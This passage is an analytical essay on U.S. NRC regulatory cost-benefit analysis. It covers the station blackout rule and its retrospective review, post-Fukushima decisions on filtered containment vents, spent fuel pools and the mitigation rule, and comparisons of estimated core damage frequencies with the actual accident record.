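The staff estimated blackout risk separately for 100 reactors, using methods from NUREG-1032, the NRC's technical study of how plant design and location affect that risk. They first assumed that every plant could already cope with a blackout for two hours, then repeated the calculation with the time the rule would require. The estimated average core damage frequency from blackouts fell by 2.6 in 100,000 per year, from 4.2 to 1.6.

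The reduction varied greatly between plants. In Rubin's analysis, the estimated risk at a plant that needed two of its three rather unreliable diesel generators fell from 9.0 to 0.6 in 100,000. At another plant, which needed only one of its three, it fell from 1.0 to 0.4. The average reduction would pass the staff's current screening, but the second plant's reduction of 0.6 in 100,000 would fall below the cutoff.

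To estimate the dose from an accident, the staff started from published figures for a worst-case release at each site and scaled them down. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the calculation was

*36.1 million person-rem × 0.33 × 0.25 = about 3 million person-rem*

The 0.33 allows for a smaller release than the worst case, and the 0.25 leaves out people more than 50 miles away. The average across all sites was about 2 million person-rem. With 25 years of operation left at each reactor, the averages give

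*100 reactors × 25 years × 2.6 in 100,000 per year × 2 million person-rem = 130,000 person-rem*

Adding up the estimates for each plant, the staff calculated that the rule would avert 143,000 person-rem of radiation exposure to the public. They included cleanup workers and rounded the total to 145,000. The main uncertainty they tested was the size of the release, and varying it alone gave totals from about 65,000 to about 215,000.

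They expected the rule to cost $61.5 million, including $1.5 million for the NRC's own work. At that cost, the rule would avert about 2,400 person-rem per million dollars. This is a little over $400 per person-rem, well under the $1,000 value the NRC then used.

The comparison is closer under the NRC's current method, which discounts future doses, as the staff's original analysis did not. Discounted at 7 percent a year over 25 years, the 145,000 person-rem falls to about 68,000, worth $68 million at the old value of $1,000 per person-rem. The rule would still have passed, helped by an estimated $38 million in avoided cleanup and replacement power costs.

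### Why the NRC found the increase substantial

The NRC had to make both findings because it did not impose the rule under the exception for adequate protection. It stated in its backfit analysis that operating experience showed no undue risk to the public. The staff also reported that all five plants in a draft of NUREG-1150, the multi-plant risk study, already met the two health objectives in the safety goals.

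To support its finding of a substantial increase, the analysis cited the 145,000 person-rem but did not compare it with a threshold. The predicted reduction was large compared with a typical plant's total core damage frequency, which earlier studies had put at 6 to 8 in 100,000. The rest of the case was qualitative. Diesels had failed in 2.2 percent of real demands, compared with 1.4 percent of tests. An undetected shared weakness could make the risk much higher than the estimate, and the grid might become less reliable. France, Britain, Sweden, Germany and Belgium had already acted against blackouts. The staff concluded that the ability to survive a blackout would add defense in depth even if the estimates were inaccurate.

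The weakest part of the prediction was its baseline. The industry had already promised to reduce the risk at plants in the 8-hour category and to write blackout procedures for every plant. When the staff assumed that owners would keep the first promise, they estimated a benefit of 61,000 person-rem at the remaining plants, at a cost of $42 million. More than half of the predicted 145,000 person-rem therefore came from plants where the owners had said they would reduce the risk themselves. The staff called the lower figure a rough estimate because they had few details of the industry's program, and they kept the higher one as the rule's benefit.

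### The review

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, which the staff finished in 2000 and published in 2003, compared what the NRC expected in 1988 with what happened in four areas: plants' ability to cope with a blackout, risk, diesel generator reliability, and costs relative to benefits. The data on outcomes came from public documents, mainly plant owners' risk studies, event reports, and separate NRC studies of equipment.

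| | Expected in 1988 | Reported in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Plants making equipment or other modifications | 39 | 72 |
| Blackout core damage frequency before the rule, per 100,000 years | 4.2 | 4.2 (same estimate) |
| Blackout core damage frequency after the rule, per 100,000 years | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Reduction | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Person-rem averted | 145,000 | 178,000 |
| Cost | $61.5 million | $237 million, or $187 million after savings |
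| Person-rem averted per million dollars | 2,400 | 954 |

The plants with the highest risk seem to have improved most. In the 1988 estimates, 23 of 100 plants had a blackout core damage frequency above 5 in 100,000 before the rule, and the staff expected five to stay above that level afterward. The later review found one such plant out of 108. It concluded that the rule had been effective and that its cost was reasonable.

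The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards broadly agreed in *Draft Report, "Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule"* (2000), a letter to the NRC's top staff official. The Union of Concerned Scientists also broadly agreed, calling the rule's contribution to safety significant, but it did not trust the numbers.

### Where the 3.2 came from

The staff calculated the reduction of 3.2 from two estimates. They took the 4.2 from the 1988 analysis and subtracted 1.0, the average in risk studies that plant owners wrote, mostly between 1991 and 1994. The 4.2 came from a simplified NRC model that assumed a two-hour coping time at every plant, while the 1.0 came from dozens of detailed models with their own data and assumptions. If a plant could have coped for five hours in 1988, the comparison would credit the rule with safety the plant already had.

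Many of the later models may not have included the rule's effects. In 1997 the NRC examined plant risk studies from the same program and found 56 plants whose models accounted for the rule. For another 51, the effect was unknown, left out, or assumed to be zero. A low blackout frequency at one of those 51 plants is poor evidence that the rule lowered it.

Offsite power had also become more reliable. In the data NUREG-1032 used, from 1968 to 1985, plants lost offsite power about 0.114 times a year. In data from 1980 to 1996, the rate was about 0.049. Blackout risk is proportional to this rate if nothing else changes, so the drop alone could have lowered the core damage frequency from 4.2 to about 1.8 in 100,000, nearly all of the reduction the staff had predicted for the rule.

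That probably overstates the grid's contribution. The 1988 analysis had already allowed for part of the trend, and most of the outages that disappeared were probably short. Long outages are the ones that exhaust batteries, and the first set of data had five that lasted more than four hours and the second had nine, although more reactors were running by then. Still, the review did not separate the effect of the rule from the effect of fewer outages. The owners' models for eight plants may also have underestimated how often those plants lost offsite power, by factors of 2 to 39 compared with the plants' own records. That would make the risk after the rule look too small and the reduction too large.

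Some owners had run the same model with and without a particular change, which is much better evidence because it holds the weather, the grid and the rest of the plant constant. Adding a diesel generator for Arkansas Nuclear One cut total core damage frequency by 23 to 36 percent at one reactor and 43 to 47 percent at the other. At Monticello in Minnesota, a procedure for switching off equipment to save the batteries cut the frequency by 17 percent. These comparisons cover only a few plants and still depend on the owner's model.

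The Union of Concerned Scientists went too far in calling these comparisons "absolutely meaningless" on the grounds that analysts can so easily alter a model's inputs. An owner could get a flattering result that way, but it is hard to build a plausible model in which an extra generator does not reduce the risk. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, wanted the core damage frequencies removed from the review because they were approximations. The NRC kept them and added a sentence of caution.

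### Four times the cost

The cost estimate was more clearly wrong than the risk estimate. After industry commenters warned that the first draft was too low, the staff raised most items by 20 to 140 percent. The final estimate was still too low by a factor of four, mainly because owners installed 19 extra power supplies that the staff had not foreseen, which cost about $174 million in total.

Even this was partly an estimate, because the staff assumed that the other generators had cost about as much as one at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which cost about $9 million. The figure of 178,000 for the dose averted is 145,000 multiplied by 3.2 and divided by 2.6, so it carries over any error in the 1988 consequence estimates.

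At $187 million, the rule cost about $1,050 per person-rem averted, slightly more than the $1,000 standard under which the NRC had adopted it. Counting the avoided costs of cleanup and replacement power would bring the figure below the standard. But in 1997 the staff had used a different method and got an average of $4,750 per person-rem. They thought a few expensive plants had pushed this average too high, and a supporting calculation suggested that the cost was below $1,000 per person-rem at about 70 percent of reactors.

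The Advisory Committee argued that the cost of improvements beyond the rule's minimum should not count against the rule. This is reasonable, but the generators added beyond that minimum also helped lower the risk. An analyst who excludes their cost should also exclude the risk they removed, but the review gives no figure for the risk reduction without them.

### Diesel generators before and after

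Diesel reliability is easier to check because plants start their generators often. Before the rule, a survey found that 11 of 78 plants had an average reliability below 95 percent, including two below 90 percent. The review found only 3 of 102 below 95 percent. By then, every plant had a formal reliability program, compared with 11 of the 78 before the rule.

However, the studies behind the later count covered 1987 to 1998 and found no trend from year to year. NUREG-1032 had already put typical reliability at about 98 percent before the rule, so any improvement must have come mostly from the worst plants. Part of that improvement may be an artifact, because the later studies combined each plant's record with industry-wide data, which tends to pull estimates for unusual plants toward the average.

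The results also depend on whether a diesel generator dismantled for maintenance counts as a failure, since it can't supply power during a real outage. About 36 of the 44 plants with a 97.5 percent target met it if maintenance is excluded, but only 8 did if maintenance while the reactor is running is counted. According to a study of five plants, increasing the share of time that diesels spend out of service from 0.7 to 4 percent could raise core damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 per year, which would cancel a good part of the rule's benefit.

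The rule may have encouraged longer maintenance. Once Davis-Besse had its extra generator, the NRC let the owner keep a safety diesel out of service for seven days instead of three while the reactor ran. At North Anna in Virginia, the limit rose from three days to fourteen. The review valued this kind of flexibility at about $50 million and subtracted that amount from the cost of the rule. It warned elsewhere that more maintenance time reduces the gain in safety, but it did not subtract that loss from the 3.2.

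Routine tests can also miss faults that matter in an emergency. At two plants, reliability was 99 percent or better over the owners' last 100 tests and demands, but 5 to 7 percentage points lower in data limited to conditions resembling a real emergency.

### What happened in real outages

The most direct evidence for the rule comes from Hurricane Andrew, which hit the Turkey Point plant in Florida in August 1992 and cut its offsite power for days. To comply with the rule, the owner had added two safety diesels to the original two. Water damage disabled five other generators. About three and a half days into the event, one of the original diesels stopped for two and a half hours.

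The other three diesels carried the load of about 3,400 kilowatts. Without the new pair, a single diesel rated for 2,850 kilowatts would have had to carry all of it. The staff judged that this diesel would most likely have failed unless the operators had shed load quickly, and its failure would have left the plant with no AC power until the other diesel restarted. It is much easier here than in the fleet average to trace how the requirement led to the equipment and how the equipment affected the outcome. The event doesn't show that the rule prevented core damage, though, because a blackout of two and a half hours would not necessarily have caused it.

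Other events showed that some of the added power sources had a shared weakness like the one in the invented diesel example. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts in 1997, the blackout generator failed to start six hours into a partial loss of offsite power because its support systems depended on the supply that had failed. At Millstone 3 in Connecticut, the batteries for a backup source would have become too weak to start it about an hour after the grid went down. Earlier tests of a gas turbine at Indian Point 2 in New York had used a live circuit, but a test in 1998 revealed that the turbine could not connect to a circuit with no power on it, as it would have to in a blackout.

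A tornado cut Davis-Besse off from the grid for 28 hours in 1998, much longer than the 4 or 8 hours that each plant had to be able to cope with. A year after Fukushima lost power, the NRC published *Station Blackout* (2012), a notice that it was considering amending the rule.

### What stronger evidence would look like

The evidence supports the conclusion that blackout risk fell and that the rule was one of the reasons. It does not show that the rule alone caused the full reduction of 3.2 in 100,000, or that the rule reduced risk by more than predicted.

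Waiting for accidents would not show whether the rule had reduced the risk as predicted, because even at the frequency before the rule, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core damage accident from a blackout only about once every 240 years.

Better evidence would start with a record of each plant's equipment and coping time in 1988. Analysts could then run the same model for every plant with and without the changes the rule caused, keeping the outage rate the same. A separate run with the newer outage rate would show how much the grid had contributed. To account for the industry's promises, analysts would have to estimate which changes owners would have made anyway.

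Plants also finished their changes at different times, and some needed only new procedures. Plants that had not yet finished could serve as a rough comparison group for diesel reliability, as long as every plant counted failures and maintenance in the same way. The groups would not be equivalent, since plants with a lower risk had less to change, so the comparison would have to follow each plant's trend over time. The best evidence on the added power sources would be a test in which the plant cuts off all the supplies a blackout would remove and runs the source for the full coping time.

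The NRC's research office also reviewed other rules, including the 1984 rule on events in which a reactor should shut down automatically but doesn't (Raughley and Lanik, 2003, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*). Such reviews need a prediction to check. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that the staff could compare the blackout rule's risk reduction with expectations only because the Commission had set an expected figure when it issued the rule. The blackout rule review recommended that new regulations, or the documents that accompany them, include quantitative objectives.

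## Proposals after Fukushima whose calculated benefit was too small

The station blackout rule prepared most American plants to go without AC power for 4 or 8 hours. On March 11, 2011, the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan lost it for days. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and within an hour a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out nearly all of its backup power. Three of the six reactors had been running, and their cores melted over the next few days. The operators needed to vent the containments to lower the pressure enough to pump in water from low-pressure sources, but without power they struggled to open the valves. Hydrogen escaped into the reactor buildings and exploded, which spread contamination and hampered efforts to cool the fuel. Evacuation kept the public's radiation doses low but could not protect homes and farmland from contamination.

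A year later the NRC issued three orders that Borchardt (2012), then its top staff official, had proposed to the Commissioners in *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned*. The first required every plant to have portable equipment and plans to keep its fuel cool after an extreme natural event. The second required reliable vents on the types of containment most like those at Fukushima, and the third required better water-level gauges in spent fuel pools. The Commission judged the portable equipment and the vents necessary for adequate protection, so no one had to show that they were worth their cost. It exempted the gauges from the backfit rule.

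Later proposals did not get this treatment. Senator Markey's office had warned that if safety upgrades had to pass a cost-benefit analysis, some might never become requirements. Vent filters and the faster removal of spent fuel from pools never did.

### What a filter would avert and what it would cost

In 2012 the United States had 31 boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments. These containments are fairly small and use a pool of water to condense steam. If the core melts, steam and hydrogen can raise the pressure until the containment breaks. Opening a vent prevents that, but the escaping gas carries radioactive material. Bubbling the gas through the pool first removes some of this material, and a filter on the vent line would catch most of the rest.

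The vents the Commission had ordered only had to work before core damage. In a November 2012 paper, SECY-12-0157, the staff asked the Commissioners to require more. The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, which accompanied the paper, gives the costs and benefits of two upgrades: a stronger vent that would keep working after the core melted, and the same vent with a filter.

The staff assumed that accidents in which the upgrades would help happen 2 times per 100,000 reactor-years, and that each reactor had 25 years left to run. With the existing vents, they put the expected dose to people within 50 miles at 10.2 person-rem per reactor per year. The stronger vent would lower this to 5.9 and the filtered vent to 2.0. The filtered vent's health benefit was therefore

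*8.2 person-rem per year × $2,000 per person-rem × 17.6 = $290,000*

where 17.6 is the discount factor for 25 years at 3 percent. At 7 percent, the benefit would be about a third smaller.

| Thousands of dollars per reactor | Stronger vent | Stronger vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 150 | 290 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 |
| Offsite property | 348 | 600 |
| Onsite property | 268 | 430 |
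| Total benefit | 777 | 1,339 |
| Total cost | 2,027 | 16,127 |

The filtered vent would cost twelve times its calculated benefit. The ratio is even worse for the filter alone, which would add about $0.56 million of benefit to the stronger vent for an extra $14.1 million. The price was disputed. Some commenters on the proposal thought it could be $30 million to $45 million, and Power Magazine reported other estimates of $30 million or more.

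The staff then changed their assumptions to see what would make the upgrade worthwhile. With accidents ten times as frequent, the filtered vent's benefit was still $2.7 million less than its cost. The benefit exceeded the cost, by about $350,000 per reactor, only when the staff also doubled the value of a person-rem to $4,000. (Elsewhere they wrote that the higher frequency was enough by itself, which their table contradicts.) Those two assumptions together gave the stronger vent without a filter a net benefit of $7.4 million, so they favored that cheaper upgrade.

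The filter's calculated benefit was larger when the staff assumed a larger release. One of the accidents used in the main estimate contaminated 72 square kilometers and caused $850 million of offsite damage. In a pessimistic simulation, the pool and the containment sprays caught little of the radioactive material, and the damage came to $33 billion. Averting that damage would be worth $11.6 million per reactor, and the averted radiation dose, estimated with similar pessimism, would be worth $2.8 million. With the onsite benefits, the total is about $14.9 million, which is just under the filter's cost even without assuming more frequent accidents.

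The staff also charted how much harm a filter would have to avert per accident to break even. At a frequency of 2 in 100,000 and a cost of $16.1 million, it would have to avert about $46 billion. The Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima puts offsite costs, which cover compensation, decontamination and waste storage, at roughly $40 billion for each of the three reactors. If American accidents did that much damage offsite and a filter averted most of it, the filter would come fairly close to breaking even at the staff's cost estimate, but not at $45 million.

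### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The staff did not claim that filters were necessary for adequate protection. They reasoned that evacuation and delaying core damage and containment failure could keep the risk to public health low. They therefore had to justify the filters as an improvement worth the cost. The NRC's usual screening doesn't work for a measure that leaves core damage frequency unchanged, so senior managers sent the proposal on to the cost-benefit comparison. The calculated benefits did not justify the cost, so the staff turned to eleven qualitative factors.

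The most persuasive argument for a filter on the containment vent concerned defense in depth. In NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, the Mark I containment had about a 75 percent chance of failing once the core was damaged. The NRC had accepted this partly because boiling-water reactors have many ways to get water to the core, which makes core damage less likely. But a long blackout disables many of those systems at once and can also disable the cooling and venting that protect the containment, so two barriers that are supposed to be independent can fail together. A filter would limit the release in most such accidents, and its performance would depend much less than the suppression pool's on how the accident unfolded.

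Other factors concerned how people would behave. Officials might approve venting sooner if they knew a filter would hold back most of the radioactive material, and fewer nearby residents might have to leave. The staff noted that most countries with these containments had installed filters or planned to. They acknowledged that their calculation left out accidents involving several reactors at one site, as happened at Fukushima.

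Two factors favored requiring nothing more. Under the Commission's 1985 policy on severe accidents, existing plants needed no further measures unless significant new safety information emerged. Requiring filters only on these containments could also mean the NRC treated different reactor designs inconsistently.

Several items on the list, such as earthquakes and accidents at more than one reactor, are reasons to think that accidents would be more frequent or more damaging than the staff estimated. The staff recognized this but could not quantify the effect. To justify the filter, those items would have had to raise the expected harm about twelvefold. An increase that large is conceivable for a hazard as poorly understood as an extreme earthquake, but the staff gave no reason to expect a factor of twelve rather than two.

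### The Commission's decision in 2013

On March 19, 2013, the Commission approved the stronger vent and postponed a decision on the filter, according to a letter from the NRC's chairman to members of Congress (Macfarlane, 2013). It gave the staff four years to finish a rule on "filtering strategies." The staff had to consider both filters and an approach, endorsed by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, that would let owners use existing systems to reduce releases by a similar amount.

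The stronger vent had also failed the numerical test, with a benefit of $0.78 million and a cost of $2.03 million. The Commission was therefore willing to approve a proposal that failed the test when the cost exceeded the benefit by a little over $1 million per reactor, but not yet when the difference was nearly $15 million.

*NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reported that only Macfarlane wanted to order filters immediately. Commissioners Apostolakis, Magwood and Ostendorff preferred to handle filtering through a rule, and Commissioner Kristine Svinicki opposed the filter order. ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reported that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, praised the postponement, while Senator Barbara Boxer of California said the Commission should accept safety experts' recommendations.

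Svinicki had explained a year earlier that she thought no American reactor would ever need a filter, because too many things would have to go wrong first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* answers that she and her colleagues had unanimously required vents, and that the same things have to go wrong before anyone opens a vent, filtered or not.

That reply was only partly right at the time. The vents ordered in 2012 were mainly meant to help prevent core damage, and before core damage the gas contains little for a filter to catch. More things therefore had to fail before a filter would be useful. The reply became stronger in 2013, when the Commission required vents that would work after the core had melted, because owners then had to prepare for the kind of release that a filter would reduce.

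Supporters of the decision also cited the accident itself. Doug True, the president of ERIN Engineering and Research, said the major problem at Fukushima had been getting the vents open, according to Power Magazine. The delays in venting led to the hydrogen explosions. A filter would not have opened a stuck valve, although it might have made officials less reluctant to try venting.

### The 2015 comparison with the safety goals

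By June 2015 the staff no longer recommended filters. *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (SECY-15-0085; Satorius, 2015) gave the Commissioners four alternatives. The first was to take no further action, and the second was to write the 2013 vent order into the regulations. The third would require owners to be able to pump in water from outside after core damage. The fourth and most demanding would add measures to reduce the release through the vents, such as filters or better use of the pool.

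In 2012 the staff had taken a general figure for core damage frequency from earlier studies. This time they had a better risk model, which traced accidents step by step from a long loss of AC power to core damage and then to a release. It included newer estimates of earthquake hazards and the portable equipment that the NRC had required in 2012. The resulting core damage frequency was lower, which reduced the value of any measure that works only after core damage.

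The staff had also learned more about adding water. Molten fuel can burn through the steel liner of a Mark I containment, letting radioactive material escape without passing through the vent or its filter. Pouring water onto the fuel can prevent this. Requiring it would also cost very little, because the industry already planned to add water to comply with the vent order.

The staff calculated no risk of prompt death in any of the cases they analyzed, and a risk of fatal cancer less than a tenth of the limit implied by the safety goals. For the scenario with the earliest release, 7.3 hours into the accident, they also calculated the risks if everyone sheltered in place instead of evacuating. Both risks stayed within their limits.

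From this, Satorius concluded that a filter could not be a substantial safety improvement, because the plants already met both numerical objectives without one. This test is stricter than the screening grid for core damage frequency, which a proposal can pass even at plants that already meet the goals. Under this test, almost no measure that only limits releases can pass at these plants, however cheap it is. The stricter test probably made no difference for the filter, since its cost also far exceeded its calculated benefit.

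Filters did better on two other measures, the area of land too contaminated to live on and the number of people who would have to stay away. The NRC has no safety goal for either. According to the NRC, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers in its 1980 proposal for safety goals but set no limit because it had not yet found a sound basis for one. After the Commission's 2013 decision on economic consequences, the NRC still counted the loss of land only in dollars.

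The staff wanted to continue with a rule that covered vents and added water but not filters, but in August 2015 the Commission ended the rulemaking and left the vent order in force. Edward Markey, by then a senator from Massachusetts, complained that the Commission had voted 3 to 1, with Commissioner Jeff Baran dissenting, against even asking for public comment on filters. The watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert reposted his statement (TMIA's *Markey*, 2015).

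### Moving spent fuel out of the pools

Used fuel gives off heat for years after it leaves the reactor, so plants keep it under water at first. The United States has no permanent repository, and owners have packed their pools more and more tightly. A typical pool now holds about six reactor cores' worth of fuel, according to the Indian Point Safe Energy Coalition's comments on a later rule, as summarized by the NRC. If an earthquake drained a pool, the metal tubes around the fuel could overheat and catch fire. Officials feared for several days that a pool at Fukushima might burn, but none did.

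The proposal was to move older fuel sooner into dry casks, which are steel and concrete containers cooled by air. Some fuel would always have to stay in the pool, so a fire would still be possible, but it would release much less cesium.

An NRC study of one boiling-water reactor's spent fuel pool had estimated that a severe earthquake would cause a radioactive release about once in 10 million years or less often. Frequencies this low make almost any precaution look expensive. If a pool fire would cost $1 trillion, a 1 in 10 million chance per year gives an expected loss of $100,000 a year, or about $1.8 million over 25 years at a 3 percent discount rate. Thinning out the fuel in one pool can take dozens of casks, each costing roughly $1 million or more.

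The staff reported their analysis in COMSECY-13-0030 in November 2013. In the base case, the cost of moving the fuel exceeded the benefit. The sensitivity cases included a higher value per person-rem and harm more than 50 miles away. When the staff combined several high assumptions, the benefit exceeded the cost in some cases. They still recommended against the requirement, because the risk to any individual would be far below the safety goals with or without it. Satorius later wrote that the staff had also considered operating history and thought further study was unlikely to support a requirement. In May 2014 the Commission agreed to do nothing more, with Macfarlane dissenting.

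The two recommendations, made only a year apart, are hard to reconcile. For both filters and casks, the main estimate was unfavorable and some pessimistic cases were favorable. In 2012 the staff treated the pessimistic cases as support for going ahead, but in 2013 they treated the safety goals as a reason to stop. The proposals did differ, since a containment failure after core damage is quite likely and a drained pool is not. But the Commission's decisions of March 2013, which came between the two recommendations, may have influenced the staff as much as the engineering did.

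### A rule with no calculated safety benefit

The NRC's largest change in requirements after Fukushima was to require portable equipment, and the rule that made this requirement permanent has no calculated safety benefit. The rule, Section 50.155, took effect in September 2019 and covers the mitigation of beyond-design-basis events, which are more extreme than those a plant's designers had to plan for. It put the 2012 orders on portable equipment and pool gauges into the regulations, along with an older requirement to prepare for large fires and explosions.

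The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Addenda* (2018) estimates a one-time cost of $7.2 million for 65 sites, or about $110,000 each. This pays for people at the plants to read the rule, check that they comply and update their procedures. The staff ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations of the cost, which depended most on the number of hours people would spend reviewing the rule. The staff did not put a dollar value on the benefits. The main one is regulatory efficiency, since the NRC would no longer have to issue a separate order or license condition for each new plant.

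This result comes from the baseline, which included the equipment because owners were already complying with the orders. The staff therefore treated its cost as already spent and its safety benefit as already achieved. Suppose the equipment had lowered a plant's core damage frequency from 3 to 1.5 in 100,000 per year. In 2012 the NRC did not have to estimate that reduction, because it had invoked adequate protection. By 2018 the base case already included the equipment, so the reduction from the rule was zero. Each step makes sense on its own, but neither produced an estimate of how much risk the equipment removed.

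The order of the decisions also reduced the filter's calculated benefit. In the same invented case, the portable equipment halves the number of core damage accidents, which halves the value of a filter. If the NRC had required filters first, the equipment would have had less harm left to avert, but this would not have counted against it because the Commission had exempted it from the cost test.

### What the Commission took out of the rule

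The staff's draft of the final rule went further than the orders. After Fukushima, the NRC had asked owners to use current methods to reassess the earthquakes and floods that could strike their sites. At many sites, the new estimates were higher than those the plants had been designed for. The draft would have required owners to account for the new estimates in their emergency plans and to protect the portable equipment against earthquakes and floods of that size. It also included requirements for staffing, communications and drills, and more detailed ones for training.

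In January 2019 the Commission voted 3 to 2 to remove all of these. The majority preferred to handle the new hazard estimates plant by plant, through a review already under way. Owners were checking their plans against the new hazards, using industry guidance that the NRC had approved. The NRC's guidance on complying with the rule still covered staffing, communications and drills. The majority thought the deleted text would have added legal obligations for work that was largely complete.

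Baran and Stephen Burns dissented, objecting that owners could now meet the rule by preparing for floods and earthquakes that engineers had estimated decades earlier, when the science was much less advanced. A voluntary assessment also gives the NRC less power if an owner later lets the preparations lapse.

The cost-benefit analysis could not settle this disagreement because the staff had included the industry's assessments of the new hazards in the baseline. A requirement to do the assessments would therefore have had little measured benefit. The requirement's value was in making sure that owners kept up the work, but the staff assumed they would do so anyway. The final document lists adequate staffing and communications among the benefits of the rule, although the Commission had just deleted the requirements for them.

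The Commission had already made a similar choice about severe accident management guidelines, the instructions that operators follow once the core is damaged. The staff wanted to require the guidelines, but in 2015 the Commission told the staff to leave them voluntary. Edwin Lyman and David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that an NRC audit after Fukushima had found that more than 10 percent of reactors had no copy of the guidelines in their control rooms. The NRC replied that the Commission had already known about the audit when it decided. Inspectors would check the guidelines and could record a problem as a "finding", but not as a violation, because no regulation required the guidelines.

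For this proposal, at least, the audit provided evidence of what happens without a requirement. If one reactor in ten lacks ready access to its instructions, a baseline that assumes every crew voluntarily follows them is too optimistic. The audit doesn't show how often this would change the outcome of an accident.

### The argument over what the calculations missed

The strongest defense of the NRC's refusals is the 2015 health calculation. By the staff's estimate, the filter would have cost 31 reactors about $500 million in total, to reduce a cancer risk that was already less than a tenth of the goal. Correcting the outdated dollar values that critics usually complain about doesn't change this much. Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group near a Massachusetts reactor with a Mark I containment, argued in its comments to the NRC that the cost-benefit tools were outdated. It was right that $2,000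 per person-rem was too low. But at the current value of $7,300, the filtered vent's benefit in the 2012 analysis rises only from $1.3 million to about $2.2 million, against a cost of $16.1 million.

Cheaper measures had also removed much of the risk. Bob Lutz, a safety consultant who commented on the mitigation rule, thought the American response was a significant safety improvement even though it differed from other countries' responses. Svinicki and the Nuclear Energy Institute could reasonably say that the industry had focused on preventing core damage, which protects the land as well as people's health.

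The critics (Macfarlane, Baran, Markey and the Union of Concerned Scientists) have a better case on contaminated land, which does not depend on showing that many people would die. The two numerical objectives count only deaths, so the 2015 comparison with them left out the benefit of a filter in keeping land habitable. The cost test does include land, but the estimate varied from less than $1 billion to $33 billion per accident, depending on how much radioactive material the pool caught.

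Defense in depth is harder to judge. The case for it is strongest when a risk model may contain errors that nobody has noticed, and a containment with a 75 percent chance of failing after core damage offers little protection against such errors. The 2015 model reduced this concern by including earthquakes and showing how water could protect the containment. The concern remained because the model's results still depended on the portable equipment working, and on people being able to use it, after a disaster that might have wrecked the site.

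The staff also left sabotage and terrorism out of the 2015 analysis. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often deliberate attacks would occur, so neither critics nor the NRC can show whether including them would have justified a filter.

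## Operating experience as a check on the calculated frequencies

In 2015 a new risk model lowered the estimated core damage frequency at the plants that might have needed filtered vents, without any observed drop in accidents. Reactors around the world have now run long enough for a rough check of such estimates against real accidents. But the result depends heavily on which accidents one counts, and no count can test the effect of a single rule.

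### The American record

American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If their average core damage frequency had been 5 in 100,000 per year throughout, the expected number of accidents would be

*5,000 reactor-years × 5 in 100,000 per year = 0.25*

which means about a 22 percent chance of at least one. There has been one, at Three Mile Island. Taken at face value, that is a frequency of 20 in 100,000, four times the assumed figure, but one event is very weak evidence. If the true frequency were 1 in 100,000, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of an accident by now. If it were 95 in 100,000, there would have been a 5 percent chance of having no more than one. Anything between those two values is reasonably consistent with the record.

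The count could also be three, by including the partial fuel melting at the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California in 1959 and at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. The range would then run from 16 to 155 in 100,000, which excludes 5 in 100,000. The case for leaving those two out is that they were small early reactors cooled by liquid sodium, and no American power plant now running resembles them.

Since Three Mile Island, the fleet has run for about 4,500 reactor-years without core damage. This shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the average frequency over that time was below 67 per 100,000 reactor-years. Lowering that limit to 5 per 100,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without core damage, or more than 600 years for the 95 reactors in Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Distinguishing a frequency of 5 per 100,000 from one of 4, about the difference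 the third power source makes, would take over a million reactor-years.

### The world record

The world's reactors have accumulated about four times as many reactor-years as America's. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts 10 events with core damage in more than 19,000 reactor-years up to the end of 2021, or one every 1,900 reactor-years. At a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the expected number would be about one. Even at 1 in 10,000, the NRC's benchmark, the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 30,000. Bad luck can't explain a gap that large, so the average reactor in that record was more dangerous than the benchmark.

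Narrower definitions give lower rates. IMechE, the British mechanical engineers' institution, counted only Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1957 Windscale fire, and got one meltdown in about 4,600 reactor-years. Its total of 14,000 reactor-years covers only civil power reactors, but Windscale was a military reactor that made plutonium, so the calculation includes the accident but not the reactor's operating time.

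Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, equivalent to four accidents in about 14,800 reactor-years. They concluded that more than one could occur worldwide within a decade. With around 440 reactors running, their rate implies 1.2 accidents in ten years. No power reactor has had a core melt in the decade since, but their rate gives about a 30 percent chance of a decade without one, so this is only weak evidence against their estimate.

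Rose and Sweeting also looked for signs that operators learn from accidents, and found few or none, depending on the database. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents, so they relied on lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. If small accidents have become harder to hide, fuller reporting could mask a real improvement. Their *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* discusses such data problems and whether accidents at the same site are statistically independent. The three core melts at Fukushima were not, because one tsunami caused them all. A frequency per reactor should count all three, but they provide little more information than one accident would.

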